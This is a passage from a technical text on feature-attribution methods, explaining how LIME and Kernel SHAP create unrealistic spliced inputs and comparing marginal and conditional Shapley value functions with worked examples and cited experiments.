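Splicing whole rows therefore distorts inputs less than drawing each missing feature separately, as LIME does. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley-based explanations for high-stakes uses, includes a variant of the Shapley value that uses separate draws, and notes that they make the off-manifold problem worse. Yet the analysts in its study rated this variant the clearest, so an explanation's clarity is not evidence that its samples were realistic.

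Categorical features can lead to more obviously impossible inputs. Many models cannot use a category such as occupation directly, so programmers replace it with one column per occupation, putting a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the rest. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) points out that LIME changes these columns independently and so produces people with two occupations or none. If fifteen occupations are equally common and LIME puts a 1 in each column with probability 1/15, about 36% of the samples have no occupation, 38% have one and 26% have two or more. KernelExplainer makes the same errors if it treats each column as a separate feature, because it can keep the 1 for the explained person's occupation and copy a second 1 from a background row.

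The user can prevent this by declaring occupation as a single categorical feature, so that LIME replaces the whole occupation at once. Patel says this only mitigates the problem, because LIME still draws the occupation independently of the other features and can generate a sample of a 17-year-old surgeon.

Even the background dataset can contain unrealistic rows. If the user summarises it with k-means, the average of two occupation codes may not correspond to any occupation. Patel avoided this by using 40 real rows from the training data.

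LIME's random deletions remove about half of the words in a text on average. A classifier that only counts words can handle the resulting fragments, since each word has the same effect in a fragment as in the full text. But if a network depends on word order, its outputs on the fragments may have little to do with how it processes whole sentences.

### Two features that are always equal

Some features determine each other completely. Patel used an extract from the 1994 US census that records each person's education twice, as a category and as a number. He removed the numeric version before training.

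A model has two binary features that are always equal. Half of the real rows are (0,0) and half are (1,1). The model returns 0 for (0,0) and 1 for (1,1). It must also return something for the two combinations that never occur, so let it return 0 for (0,1) and 1 + c for (1,0), where c can be any number. The explained instance is (1,1), and the background dataset contains one row of each kind. KernelExplainer then makes these spliced rows:

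| Features kept | Spliced rows | Outputs | Value of the coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0) and (1,1) | 0 and 1 | 1/2 |
| first | (1,0) and (1,1) | 1 + c and 1 | 1 + c/2 |
| second | (0,1) and (1,1) | 0 and 1 | 1/2 |
| both | (1,1) and (1,1) | 1 and 1 | 1 |

Averaging each feature's contribution over the two possible orders gives the attributions:

$$\begin{aligned}
\phi_1 &= \tfrac12\Bigl[\bigl(1+\tfrac{c}{2}\bigr)-\tfrac12\Bigr]+\tfrac12\Bigl[1-\tfrac12\Bigr]=\tfrac12+\tfrac{c}{4}\\
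\phi_2 &= \tfrac12\Bigl[\tfrac12-\tfrac12\Bigr]+\tfrac12\Bigl[1-\bigl(1+\tfrac{c}{2}\bigr)\Bigr]=-\tfrac{c}{4}
\end{aligned}$$

LIME draws the two features separately, so all four combinations are equally common in a large sample. If the combinations also have equal weights, each coefficient is the average output when the feature matches the explained instance, minus the average output when it does not. For the first feature this is (1 + 1 + c)/2 − 0 = 1 + c/2. For the second it is 1/2 − (1 + c)/2 = −c/2.

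| c | Output for (1,0) | KernelExplainer: first, second | LIME: first, second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| −2 | −1 | 0, 1/2 | 0, 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 3/2, −1 | 3, −2 |

The three models give the same output for every real row, so no test on real data could tell them apart. But according to the explanations, the first model relies only on the first feature and the second model only on the second. In the third model, the second feature appears to count against the prediction. Setting c to 4a − 2 makes KernelExplainer give the first feature any chosen attribution a. Adding real rows to the background would not help, because each would be another (0,0) or (1,1).

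LIME's numbers are twice as large because LIME compares a 1 with a 0, while KernelExplainer compares a 1 with the background, where half the rows already have a 1.

Bounds on the model's output limit how far the attributions can be distorted. If the model returns probabilities, its outputs p on (1,0) and q on (0,1) must lie between 0 and 1. KernelExplainer attributes 1/4 + (p − q)/4 to the first feature and 1/4 − (p − q)/4 to the second, so each attribution lies between 0 and 1/2. Changing p and q can still move all the credit from one feature to the other without changing the model's prediction on any real input.

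The formula for the example is x₁ + c·x₁(1 − x₂), and the term with c is zero whenever the two features are equal. The same freedom exists in larger models, and *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) describes the general case. If n features arise from d hidden causes with very little noise, the real data satisfy n − d equations. These equations make it possible to rewrite a model in many ways without changing its outputs on real data. Spliced rows usually break the equations, so the rewritten models return different outputs on them and receive different explanations.

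### Experiments from 2020 and 2021

*On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with points that form a ring in the plane. All the background rows lie on the ring, but the rows Kernel SHAP makes from them do not. On a circle of radius 1, for example, the explained instance might be (0.6, 0.8) and a background row (−0.8, 0.6). Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (0.6, 0.6), which is inside the circle, and (−0.8, 0.8), which is outside. A point with first coordinate 0.6 is on the circle only if its second coordinate is 0.8 or −0.8.

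Low correlations between features do not prove that splicing is safe. When points are spread evenly around a ring, the coordinates have zero correlation even though each almost determines the other, so a user who checked only for correlations would miss the dependence.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also trained two classifiers, a random forest and a LightGBM model, to distinguish real rows from spliced ones. This check requires no knowledge of how the features depend on each other. The classifiers did significantly worse when the replacement values came from rows close to the explained instance. Using nearby rows also changes what the explanation compares. Such a classifier tests whether samples look real, but it cannot show whether the explained model behaves unusually on them.

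Frye and colleagues tested how this affects explanations. Their "off-manifold" Shapley values use the same marginal value function as KernelExplainer, so their results apply to it apart from differences in sampling, although they did not use KernelExplainer itself.

Frye and colleagues ran one experiment in which they knew the correct explanations in advance. They generated 10,000 rows with 20 features, 1% of them outliers. In a normal row, all 20 features are noisy readings of a single hidden value, which is either 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five features are readings of the opposite value. They fitted an isolation forest, a model that detects unusual rows, and it classified every row correctly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless the first five features received the five largest attributions.

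A quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level, and two thirds were wrong at the highest. The error rate was far lower when Frye and colleagues drew missing values from the correct conditional distribution, which they knew because they had generated the data.

A single splice illustrates the cause. Suppose an outlier has five readings near 0 and fifteen near 1, and we keep only features 6 to 10, which are all near 1. If the background row's readings are all near 0, the spliced row has five readings near 1 and fifteen near 0. It looks as strange as a real outlier, although it contains none of the five readings that made the original strange. Frye and colleagues plotted the forest's outputs and confirmed that splicing creates outliers this way.

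Two design details make the failure look worse than it might be elsewhere. An isolation forest measures how unusual a row is, so unusual samples affect it more directly than they would affect, say, a linear price model. The criterion is also strict, since one misplaced feature among the top five makes the whole explanation count as wrong.

In one of several experiments on real data, Frye and colleagues used a neural network to estimate from eight physical characteristics whether an abalone, a kind of sea snail, was older than the median age. The network was 78% accurate. They averaged the attributions over many animals so that the total reflected the network's accuracy. One feature received a large negative value, as if it made the network less accurate. They trace this to the tight correlations among four weights and three lengths, which splicing ignores.

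For handwritten digits, the features were the pixels of black-and-white images. The network recognised 98% of the digits, but after splicing it could make sensible predictions only when a coalition kept most of the pixels. The marginal explanations were faint and spread over the whole area of the digit, while the conditional ones followed the pen strokes.

Frye and colleagues compared two neural networks that used the census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The networks were equally accurate and gave the same answer for over 98.5% of the data, yet the average marginal attribution for sex was zero in the second network. A biased model can therefore receive harmless-looking explanations from both LIME and KernelExplainer.

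Frye and colleagues also measured how well the value of a coalition predicts the model's output for the complete real row. This comes close to testing whether the model behaves normally on the samples. They compared averages over spliced rows with the estimates of a second network, which they trained to predict the model's output from the features kept. The numbers are mean squared errors:

| Data | Averages over spliced rows | Trained estimates |
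|---|---|---|
| Drug use (10 features) | 0.0634 | 0.0441 |
| Census (13 features) | 0.0344 | 0.0250 |
| Abalone (8 features) | 0.0647 | 0.0200 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0121 |

Spliced rows were bound to do worse, because a conditional average minimises this error by definition and the second network approximates that average. The size of the gap is more informative. Splicing raised the error by 44% for drug use and 38% for the census, but more than tripled it for abalone and digits, so off-manifold samples are a much bigger problem in some datasets than in others.

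### How often the samples are impossible

Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *RelShap*, counted impossible inputs directly. They note that many training tables come from databases in which some columns determine others. In their example, a bank records each applicant's age and life stage, and everyone aged 35 has the life stage "middle". When Kernel SHAP keeps a 35-year-old applicant's age and fills in the other columns from a 63-year-old, it creates a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older".

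The bank's model had rejected this applicant, and Kernel SHAP ranked life stage as the main driver of the prediction, with an attribution of +0.23. When Lee and colleagues allowed only rows that satisfied the rule, life stage's attribution fell to exactly zero and age ranked first. They used every coalition and every background row in both calculations, which rules out sampling error. It is less clear that zero is the better answer, since the model may use life stage.

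They then built a case with a known answer, much like the example of the two equal features. A function returned 1 for applicants over 50 and 0 for everyone else. It also added an amount that depended on life stage, but only if age and life stage contradicted each other, so only age mattered for real applicants. As Lee and colleagues increased this amount step by step, life stage received the larger attribution more and more often. Age and life stage contradicted each other in 31.8% of Kernel SHAP's coalitions at every step, so only the model's response to these impossible samples had changed.

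In nine datasets, Lee and colleagues searched for exact rules by which one or two features determine another. They counted the coalitions that broke at least one rule after Kernel SHAP had filled in the missing features. They also measured how much the three highest-ranked features changed when the samples had to obey the rules, with a score of 0 if the top three stayed the same and 1 if all three changed. They averaged this score over four types of model and three ways of estimating Shapley values, including Kernel SHAP.

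| Dataset | Features | Kernel SHAP coalitions that break a rule | Change in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| UW-CSE | 7 | 6% | 0.34 |
| German Credit | 20 | 19% | 0.39 |
| Amazon Employee Access | 9 | 56% | 0.27 |
| Synthetic loan data | 11 | 80% | 0.47 |
| MovieLens 20M | 5 | 88% | 0.48 |
| SpeedDating | 121 | 89% | 0.64 |
| Churn Modelling | 11 | 90% | 0.30 |
| Churn | 20 | 96% | 0.55 |
| TPC-H | 22 | 99% | 0.63 |

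In seven of the nine datasets, more than half of the coalitions broke at least one rule. Some of these shares are high because the dataset has many rules. Churn, for example, has 29, and on average each one failed in about 24% of the coalitions.

The counts can be too high, because a rule that holds in every row of a small dataset may be a coincidence. This is most likely for rules with two conditions, and all six rules in German Credit, which has 1,000 rows, have two. The counts can also be too low, because the search misses combinations that are merely implausible. For example, a flat of 20 square metres with six rooms breaks no exact rule unless some feature determines the number of rooms. The datasets are also not a random selection, since several come from relational databases, where such rules are common.

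The last two columns of the table are only loosely related. Churn Modelling had far more broken rules than German Credit, but its top three features changed less. Lee and colleagues say that frequent violations do not prove that explanations change, because that also depends on the model's response. The evidence for Kernel SHAP is weaker than it looks in the table. Averaged over all their settings, the change in its top three was 0.10 below the midpoint of the range they would expect from random changes to a ranking. The other two estimators were above that midpoint.

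Work on malware detection illustrates how difficult it is to infer impossible samples from statistical dependence alone. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, study models that classify Windows programs by features such as byte frequencies, text strings and file headers. These features all describe one file, so they depend on one another. Mohseni and colleagues prove that splicing must then change the distribution of the data. If C is the group of features kept and C̄ the rest, and both the explained file and the background file are random draws, the spliced rows follow the product of two separate distributions:

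$$Q_C = P(X_C)\,P(X_{\bar C})$$

This equals the real joint distribution only if the two groups are independent. Their mutual information, which measures any kind of dependence, is zero exactly when they are independent.

The proof is correct but establishes less than Mohseni and colleagues conclude from it. They write that no real program would have the spliced combinations of features, but a different distribution may contain the same combinations in different proportions. For instance, height and weight are dependent. Splicing two people's records makes tall, light people too common, but it usually gives a person who could exist.

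The measurements by Mohseni and colleagues leave the same gap. In two of their three datasets, they found correlations among byte frequencies, strings and byte entropy (how random the bytes look). In the third, they measured how much pairs of feature groups reveal about the model's prediction together, beyond what each reveals alone, and found up to about 0.20 bits. That result does not show that splicing creates unreal files, because independent features can also be informative only in combination. For example, if a program is malicious when exactly one of two coin tosses comes up heads, neither toss alone reveals anything, yet every combination of tosses is possible. The case that splicing creates unreal files in malware data therefore rests on the correlations and on what is known about how programs are built. Mohseni and colleagues did not count unreal rows, as Lee and colleagues did.

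The problem is also small in some datasets. *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?* (2025) uses Shapley values to find differences between real and synthetic tables. In one dataset, which includes age, education and occupation, most features depended only weakly on one another, and marginal and conditional Shapley values roughly agreed for most rows. The two value functions generally differ unless the features are independent, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* correctly states, but the difference can be too small to matter.

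Two features can be weakly dependent on average but strongly dependent in part of the data. In the same dataset, age and education were more closely linked among young people, many of whom were still studying. A spliced row that combines an age of 18 with a doctorate is impossible, even if age and education are nearly unrelated at 50. KernelExplainer explains one prediction at a time, so the relevant dependence is the one around the explained instance.

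### When behaviour on unreal inputs matters

Defenders of marginal replacement can answer that a model's outputs on unreal inputs are still part of its behaviour. In the example with c = 4, the second feature's attribution of −1 reflects a real drop in the model's output, from 5 to 1, when the first feature is 1 and the second changes from 0 to 1. The explanation is wrong only if the user takes it to describe what happens among real rows.

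Another argument supports the reply. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) says that researchers once treated the marginal value function as a convenient approximation to the conditional one, but others later argued that the marginal version may be preferable because it always gives zero to a feature the model does not use. When c = 0, the model ignores the second feature, and KernelExplainer correctly gives that feature zero even though it always equals the first. A conditional value function can credit an unused feature for the information it carries about a used one. The paper mainly uses conditional value functions itself, so its account of the argument is not a defence of its own method.

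The strength of this reply depends on what the user wants to know. An engineer looking for errors in a model's formula may want these comparisons. They also matter if unusual combinations could reach the model later, for example because one sensor fails while the others keep working, or because a clerk mistypes an age. In the two-feature example, a single faulty entry could produce (1,0) and an output of 5, which would be useful to know in advance.

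A rejected loan applicant, by contrast, wants to know which of her characteristics led to the decision. Every 35-year-old has the life stage "middle", so the model's score for a 35-year-old with the life stage "older" is irrelevant to her case and to anybody else's. If that score changes the order of the reasons she is given, the explanation is misleading for her purpose, even though every number in it is a correct Shapley value.

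Frye and colleagues object that splicing is also a poor way to study a model's formula. The training data barely constrain the outputs for unreal inputs, and neural networks are known to behave erratically on inputs unlike their training data. In the example, c may be an accident of one training run. An attribution that depends on c is then correct for this copy of the model but may change when someone retrains it on the same data.

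Retraining can reveal this problem. If two versions of a model give the same outputs on real rows, and KernelExplainer uses the same coalitions and background rows for both, any difference in their attributions must come from outputs on unreal rows. A simpler check uses only one model and compares its outputs on the spliced rows with its outputs on real data, as Frye and colleagues did for the isolation forest. If the model labels 1% of real rows as outliers but a large share of the spliced ones, the attributions largely describe how it reacts to splicing. Similar outputs are weaker evidence, because a model can return ordinary values for impossible inputs while following a different rule there.

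## What it means for a feature to be missing

LIME and KernelExplainer have no way to leave a feature out, so they splice in another value, which can produce an impossible row. For example, a model that prices flats by area, floor and distance needs all three numbers. To remove the distance, both methods enter a different distance and treat the change in the output as the effect of the removal.

A replacement value also gives the model information. If a missing distance is replaced with 8 kilometres, the model predicts the price of a flat 8 kilometres out. Its input doesn't show that the distance is unknown, whereas a person reading a form with the distance left blank would see this and could allow for it.

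### Common replacements

| Replacement | Where it occurs | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Values from background rows | KernelExplainer with many background rows | One complete row per background row; KernelExplainer averages the outputs |
| The mean | KernelExplainer with a single average row | One row, possibly with a value that no real row has, such as 2.4 rooms |
| Zero | KernelExplainer with a single row of zeros | A row with a real zero, such as a balance of nothing or a black pixel |
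| A grey patch | LIME for images, as published in 2016 | A picture that contains a grey area |
| A deleted word | LIME for text | A shorter text, which may have a different meaning |

What zero means depends on how the programmer encoded the data. If every feature has been rescaled to a mean of 0, a row of zeros is the average row. If the features are unscaled bank balances, it represents a customer with no money.

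A feature that already has the replacement value always gets an attribution of zero, because replacing it changes nothing. Suppose a model reads handwritten digits in white (1) on black (0), and the user chooses zero as the replacement. The pixels in the two gaps on the left side of a 3 are already zero, so they get no attribution, although those gaps are the main difference between a 3 and an 8. But Frye and colleagues found that explanations of digits using conditional values also highlighted important regions outside the strokes.

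A grey patch in a photograph of an elephant has the same weakness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists blurred images and paraphrased sentences among the other references in use. A blurred image keeps the colours and large shapes, so the attributions cover only the detail that blurring removes.

Deleting a word can change a text's meaning. Without "not", "The film was not good" becomes "The film was good". The classifier's output will probably change a lot, which correctly shows that "not" matters. But the new output is for a favourable review, which is different from the original review with one word hidden.

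### The background determines the comparison

In the example of the two features that are always equal, take the model with c = 0, which simply returns the first feature. The explained instance is (1,1). KernelExplainer's attributions depend on the background:

| Background | Starting value | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both real rows, (0,0) and (1,1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Only (0,0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
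| Only (1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three explanations are correct. They explain why the output is higher than average, why it is higher than for (0,0), and why it is no different from the output for (1,1).

The attributions for a whole background are the average of the attributions for its rows, which are 1 and 0 for the first feature here. This holds for any model, because each coalition's value is an average over background rows and Shapley values are linear in the coalition values.

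Averaging can hide large differences. In the earlier pricing example, the flat of 80 square metres had an attribution of 0 for area and +64,000 euros for distance. The 0 is the average of two large effects that cancel out. Against the background flat of 50 square metres alone, the attributions are +90,000 for area and +32,000 for distance. Against the flat of 110 square metres alone, they are −90,000 and +96,000.

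The right background therefore depends on the question. A rejected loan applicant may want to know how she differs from the people who got a loan, so the background for her explanation should contain only approved applicants. With a background of all applicants, the explanation also compares her with other rejected applicants.

### Summarising the background with k-means

A large background takes a lot of computation. Patel used 1,500 coalitions and 40 background rows, which required 60,000 model outputs per explanation. His full training set of 32,561 rows would have required almost 49 million. SHAP's documentation therefore suggests using the whole training set as a background only for small problems.

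K-means replaces each group of similar rows with its average, called a centroid, which may not resemble any real row. For example, if (0,0) and (1,1) form one group, their centroid is (½,½), and the model has to return an output for it.

With c = 0, the model could be a decision tree that returns 1 if the first feature is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. This tree returns 0 for the centroid, so the first feature gets an attribution of 1, as if the background were the row (0,0). A tree with a threshold of 0.4 makes the same predictions on real rows but returns 1 for the centroid, so the first feature gets an attribution of 0. With the full background, the attribution is 1/2 for both trees. Using more centroids reduces this problem, and here two would reproduce the real rows exactly.

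Patel avoided averaging category codes by using real rows. The average of occupation codes 6 and 7 is 6.5, which matches no occupation, so his model would have received an input without a valid occupation. The k-means function in shap can round each entry to the nearest value in the data, which gives a valid code but not a meaningful average. For example, codes 2 and 14 average to 8, which may be an occupation unrelated to either. A sample of real rows avoids both problems, but the attributions then depend on which rows are in the sample.

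### Marginal and conditional value functions

Even a background of real rows leaves open whether the replacement values should fit the values that the explained instance keeps. The marginal value function ignores the kept values, and the conditional one takes them into account. For features with a limited number of values, the two are

$$\begin{aligned}
v_{\text{marg}}(S) &= \sum_{z} P(X_{\bar S}=z)\, f(x_S, z)\\
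v_{\text{cond}}(S) &= \sum_{z} P(X_{\bar S}=z \mid X_S = x_S)\, f(x_S, z)
\end{aligned}$$

Here X is a random row from the population, S is the set of features kept, S̄ is the set of missing ones, and z runs over the possible combinations of values for the missing features. For continuous features, integrals replace the sums. Some papers call the marginal version interventional and the conditional version observational.

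Both formulas average the same model outputs and differ only in the weights. If the missing features are independent of the kept ones, knowing x_S does not change the probability of any z, so the weights are identical and the two formulas give the same value. If this holds for every coalition, the Shapley values are identical too.

In the example of the two equal features, the weights differ. Given that the first feature is 1, the second must be 1, so the conditional version gives the impossible row (1,0) a weight of zero:

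| Features kept | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| first | 1 + c/2 | 1 |
| second | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Under the conditional version, the value of either feature determines the value of the other. The feature added first therefore accounts for the entire rise from 1/2 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 1/4.

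This result holds for every c. The model's output for (1,0), which could shift the marginal attributions by any amount, no longer has any influence. But when c = 0, the model ignores the second feature, and that feature still gets half of the credit.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about which value function to use. Chen and colleagues (2020) described the choice as "true to the model or true to the data". According to Patel, they concluded that the two versions suit different questions and that neither is correct in every case.

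Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argue for conditional values. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with a conditional expectation, so Aas and colleagues treat the marginal version as a rough approximation. The conditional expectation also has a clear meaning. If someone knows only that a flat's area is 80 square metres, the conditional expectation is the guess at the model's valuation with the smallest expected squared error. A feature's attribution is the average change in that guess when the person learns the feature's value.

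The choice between conditional and marginal estimates can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues explained a model that predicted mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. The two estimates nearly agreed for features that were almost independent of the rest, such as how much a savings balance varied. They differed greatly for the highest checking account balance, which depended on many other features. Aas and colleagues also added up the attributions within groups of related features. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under the conditional estimate lowered it most under the marginal one.

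Frye and colleagues also argue that marginal attributions can hide bias. If a person's sex follows exactly from the other features, a programmer can replace the input for sex with a calculation from those features. Sex then has a marginal attribution of zero, yet every real person gets the same prediction as before. Frye and colleagues came close to this with the census network, which they retrained with a penalty for changing its output when someone switched the recorded sex. After retraining, its marginal attribution for sex was zero, but its conditional attribution for sex was much the same as before.

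Frye and colleagues also compared conditional values with the effect of training models without some of the features. Using a dataset on drug use with ten features, they trained a separate random forest for each of the 1,024 coalitions and calculated how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed closely with the averaged conditional attributions of the forest that used all ten features. Frye and colleagues also show that, for a perfect model, the conditional value of a coalition is the true probability of the outcome given the known features. The attributions then describe which features predict the outcome in the data, which can be useful but is not the same as describing how the model calculates its output.

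*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) sets out the main argument for marginal values, which comes from Janzing and colleagues (2020). The argument is that to find what an input contributes, one should set it to a value and see what the model does. Setting a value is different from observing it. A clerk who learns that an applicant is 35 can infer the applicant's life stage, but typing 35 into the age field doesn't change the life-stage field. Because changing one model input leaves the others as they were, the replacement values should come from their marginal distribution. On this view, the marginal version is the correct definition even when features are dependent.

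This argument is about the model's inputs, not the people or flats they describe. If the applicant really were ten years older, her life stage might change too. Taufiq and colleagues cite Heskes and colleagues (2020) for a version that includes such effects but requires a causal model of the features.

Taufiq and colleagues show the cost of conditional values with a model that returns its first feature, x₁, and ignores its second, x₂. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation ρ is 0.85. Given x₂, the expected value of the first feature is ρx₂, so the conditional attributions are

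$$\phi_1 = x_1 - \tfrac12\rho x_2, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\rho x_2$$

For an instance with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1, the feature the model uses gets an attribution of 0.075, and the unused feature gets 0.425. The formula implies that the unused feature gets the larger attribution for about 32% of instances. Taufiq and colleagues tested 500 instances and found that this happened in more than 30% of them. With marginal values, the unused feature always gets zero.

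Simulations like these cannot settle the dispute, because each side measures error against its own definition of the true values. Aas and colleagues use the conditional values, and Taufiq and colleagues use the marginal values of the unaltered model.

The example of the equal features shows why a better formula can't solve this problem either. Let model A return the first feature and model B return the second. They agree on both real rows, so if attributions depend only on outputs for real rows, A and B must get the same attributions. If unused features must also get zero, the second feature gets zero for A and the first gets zero for B. Both attributions would then be zero for both models, but they have to add up to 1/2. So no additive explanation can both ignore impossible rows and always give unused features zero. This outright contradiction arises only when some combinations of features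 never occur, because otherwise A and B give different outputs on some real rows.

A user therefore has to decide which property matters more. An engineer who wants to know whether a column can be deleted needs marginal values, which are zero for unused features. The conditional attribution of 1/4 would wrongly suggest that deleting the second column from model A would change its predictions. Someone who wants to know which information is associated with the model's decisions about real people should use conditional values.

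Neither marginal nor conditional attributions are enough to audit a model for bias. A marginal attribution of zero for sex does not rule out bias, as the census network shows. A nonzero conditional attribution for sex does not prove that a model infers sex from other features, because a model that uses only occupation can also produce one if men and women tend to have different occupations.

If it doesn't matter how the attribution is divided between two related features, treating them as a single feature avoids the problem. In the example, KernelExplainer would replace both values together and never create (1,0) or (0,1). The pair gets 1/2 under both value functions and for every c. Adding up separate attributions afterwards, as Aas and colleagues did for the mortgage data, is less reliable because those attributions still come from rows where only some of the group's values were replaced.

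### Restricting the samples to realistic rows

Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It makes spliced rows as KernelExplainer does, but discards those outside a region Z of realistic inputs. With X_S̄ drawn from the marginal distribution, the value of a coalition is

$$v_Z(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \,\big|\, (x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in Z\bigr]$$

The user can train a classifier to recognise realistic rows and average the model's outputs over the spliced rows it accepts. The attributions stay close to marginal values when the region Z is wide, and narrowing Z moves them farther away but gives more protection against strange outputs. The rule-based filter in *RelShap* is similar but needs no classifier, because Z is the set of rows that satisfy the rules.

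For the model that returns its first feature, ManifoldShap gave the unused second feature the larger attribution in 4% of instances. Taufiq and colleagues then added five times the second feature to the model's output outside a region that contained 99.9% of the data. The test error stayed at zero. The second feature now had the larger marginal attribution in more than half of the instances, but the larger ManifoldShap attribution in only about 10%.

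They also built a classifier for data on criminal defendants. It used only race for realistic rows and only two artificial columns, both correlated with race, for all others. Under both marginal and conditional values, an artificial column ranked first more often than race did. Under ManifoldShap, race ranked first for most defendants and an artificial column never did. The test favoured ManifoldShap because the region in which the classifier used race was also the region Z. A user who has to guess where a model behaves normally won't have such a good match.

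ManifoldShap cannot avoid the conflict between models A and B. If Z contains only (0,0) and (1,1), ManifoldShap gives each feature 1/4, as the conditional version does.

### Estimating conditional values

The conditional version requires the distribution of the missing features given the kept ones, for every coalition. With 10 yes-or-no features, one can often find real rows that match the explained instance on the kept features. Continuous features hardly ever match exactly, so the distribution has to be estimated.

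Aas and colleagues keep KernelExplainer's regression and change only the replacement values. One of their methods weights each background row by its similarity to the explained instance:

$$w_S(b) = \exp\left(-\frac{D_S(x,b)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This weight has the same form as LIME's proximity kernel but a different purpose. It determines how much a background row counts when it supplies values for the missing features, and the distance D_S uses only the features in the coalition S. If the coalition includes the flat's area, which is 80 square metres, a background flat of 78 square metres counts far more than one of 200 square metres.

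With a small σ, the estimate uses only the closest rows, so it fits the kept values well but depends on few rows. With a large σ, it uses more rows, but they match those values less closely, and as σ goes to infinity the method becomes ordinary Kernel SHAP. The method works poorly when a coalition keeps many features, because few rows are similar in all of them.

Another method assumes the features follow a joint normal distribution, for which the conditional distribution has an exact formula. A variant converts each feature to a normal scale, draws samples, and converts them back. Aas and colleagues also combine methods, using similar rows for coalitions of up to three features and the normal distribution for larger ones.

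In a test of these methods on simulated data with ten skewed, dependent features, the mean absolute error relative to the conditional values was 1.182 for the marginal version, 0.377 for the method using a normal distribution, 0.307 for the method using weighted rows and 0.199 for the best combination. In a simpler test with three normally distributed features and a linear model, the marginal version was worse than all the alternatives at correlations above 0.05.

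The R package *shapr* implements these methods and lets the user choose a different one for each coalition size. It also offers decision trees that predict the missing features from the kept ones. The package draws replacement values from the training rows that fall into the same branch as the explained instance. Unlike the other methods, this one handles categorical features directly.

One can also train a regression model to predict f(x) from the kept features alone, without replacement values. This needs either a separate regression for each coalition or a single one that also receives a list of the missing features. The training table for a single regression can be very large. With 1,000 original rows, the table has 254,000 rows for 8 features and more than 65 million for 16.

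Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) compare all these approaches in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*. When the true conditional values are unknown, they score each method by the mean squared error between its estimated value of a coalition and the model's output for the complete row, a measure they take from Frye and colleagues. This error can't reach zero, because a few features rarely determine the output. But the difference between two methods' scores equals, on average, the difference between their squared errors relative to the true conditional values.

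| Method | Abalone (7 features) | Diabetes (10) | Wine (11) | Census (14) | Processor time, census |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal replacement | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 | 1.2 hours |
| Normal distribution | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – | – |
| Generative neural network | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 | 5.5 days |
| Separate linear regressions | 1.684 | 0.126 | 0.146 | 0.043 | 9 hours |
| Separate boosted trees | 1.190 | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.026 | 35 days |
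| Separate random forests | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 | 99 days |

The scores are comparable only within a column. On the abalone data, every conditional method scored far better than marginal replacement. On the wine and census data, linear regressions scored slightly worse than marginal replacement, even though this measure favours conditional values. A poor conditional estimate therefore has no advantage over marginal replacement. In simulations, Olsen and colleagues found that marginal replacement also did relatively better with only 100 training rows, because the dependence between features is hard to learn from so few.

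No method was best in every case. Olsen and colleagues recommend assuming a particular distribution if it is nearly correct, and otherwise using a generative method or a regression similar in form to the explained model. Their measure scores the coalition values, and errors in these can cancel out in the attributions. In their simulations, however, scoring the attributions instead ranked the methods in much the same order.

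Frye and colleagues could calculate the lowest possible score for the drug-use data, 0.0436, because the features were all yes-or-no. The network they trained to predict the model's output scored close to this minimum, removing almost all of the avoidable error of spliced rows. A generative network scored 0.0536 and removed about half. The prediction network also needed roughly a tenth as many runs of the explained model, but it has to be retrained for every new model, whereas the generative network can be reused for any model of the same data.

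The long computing time in the census column comes from training a regression for each of 16,382 coalitions. With fewer features, conditional values can take little more time than marginal ones. In one simulation with eight features, Olsen and colleagues needed about 36 minutes of processor time for 250 marginal explanations and 37 minutes for conditional ones using the normal distribution. The two were close because most of the time went to running the explained model. A set of flexible regressions took 100 seconds to train and then produced all 250 explanations in half a second.

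*Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025) proposes faster approximations of these values and compares them with two methods from shapr. Patel (2026) kept the marginal defaults of shap and LIME and treated this as a limit on his conclusions.

LIME's samples have the same problem. Taufiq and colleagues cite a similar remedy by Saito and colleagues (2020), who use a generative network to make the perturbed samples more realistic.

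## Adding up separate contributions when features interact

Better replacement values give better coalition values, but LIME and KernelExplainer still summarise those values with one number per feature. This additive summary matches every coalition value exactly only if each feature adds the same amount whichever other features are present. Features interact when the amount one adds depends on the others, and neither method's output shows these interactions.

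For two features, the interaction is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects:

$$I_{12} = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

In the fever and cough example, this is 2 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −8. Each symptom alone adds 5, so a patient with both would score 10 if the effects added up, but the model returns 2.

Larger groups of features can interact as well. One can write any value function exactly as a sum with one term for each group of features T, where the term α_T counts only if the whole group is present:

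$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} \alpha_T$$

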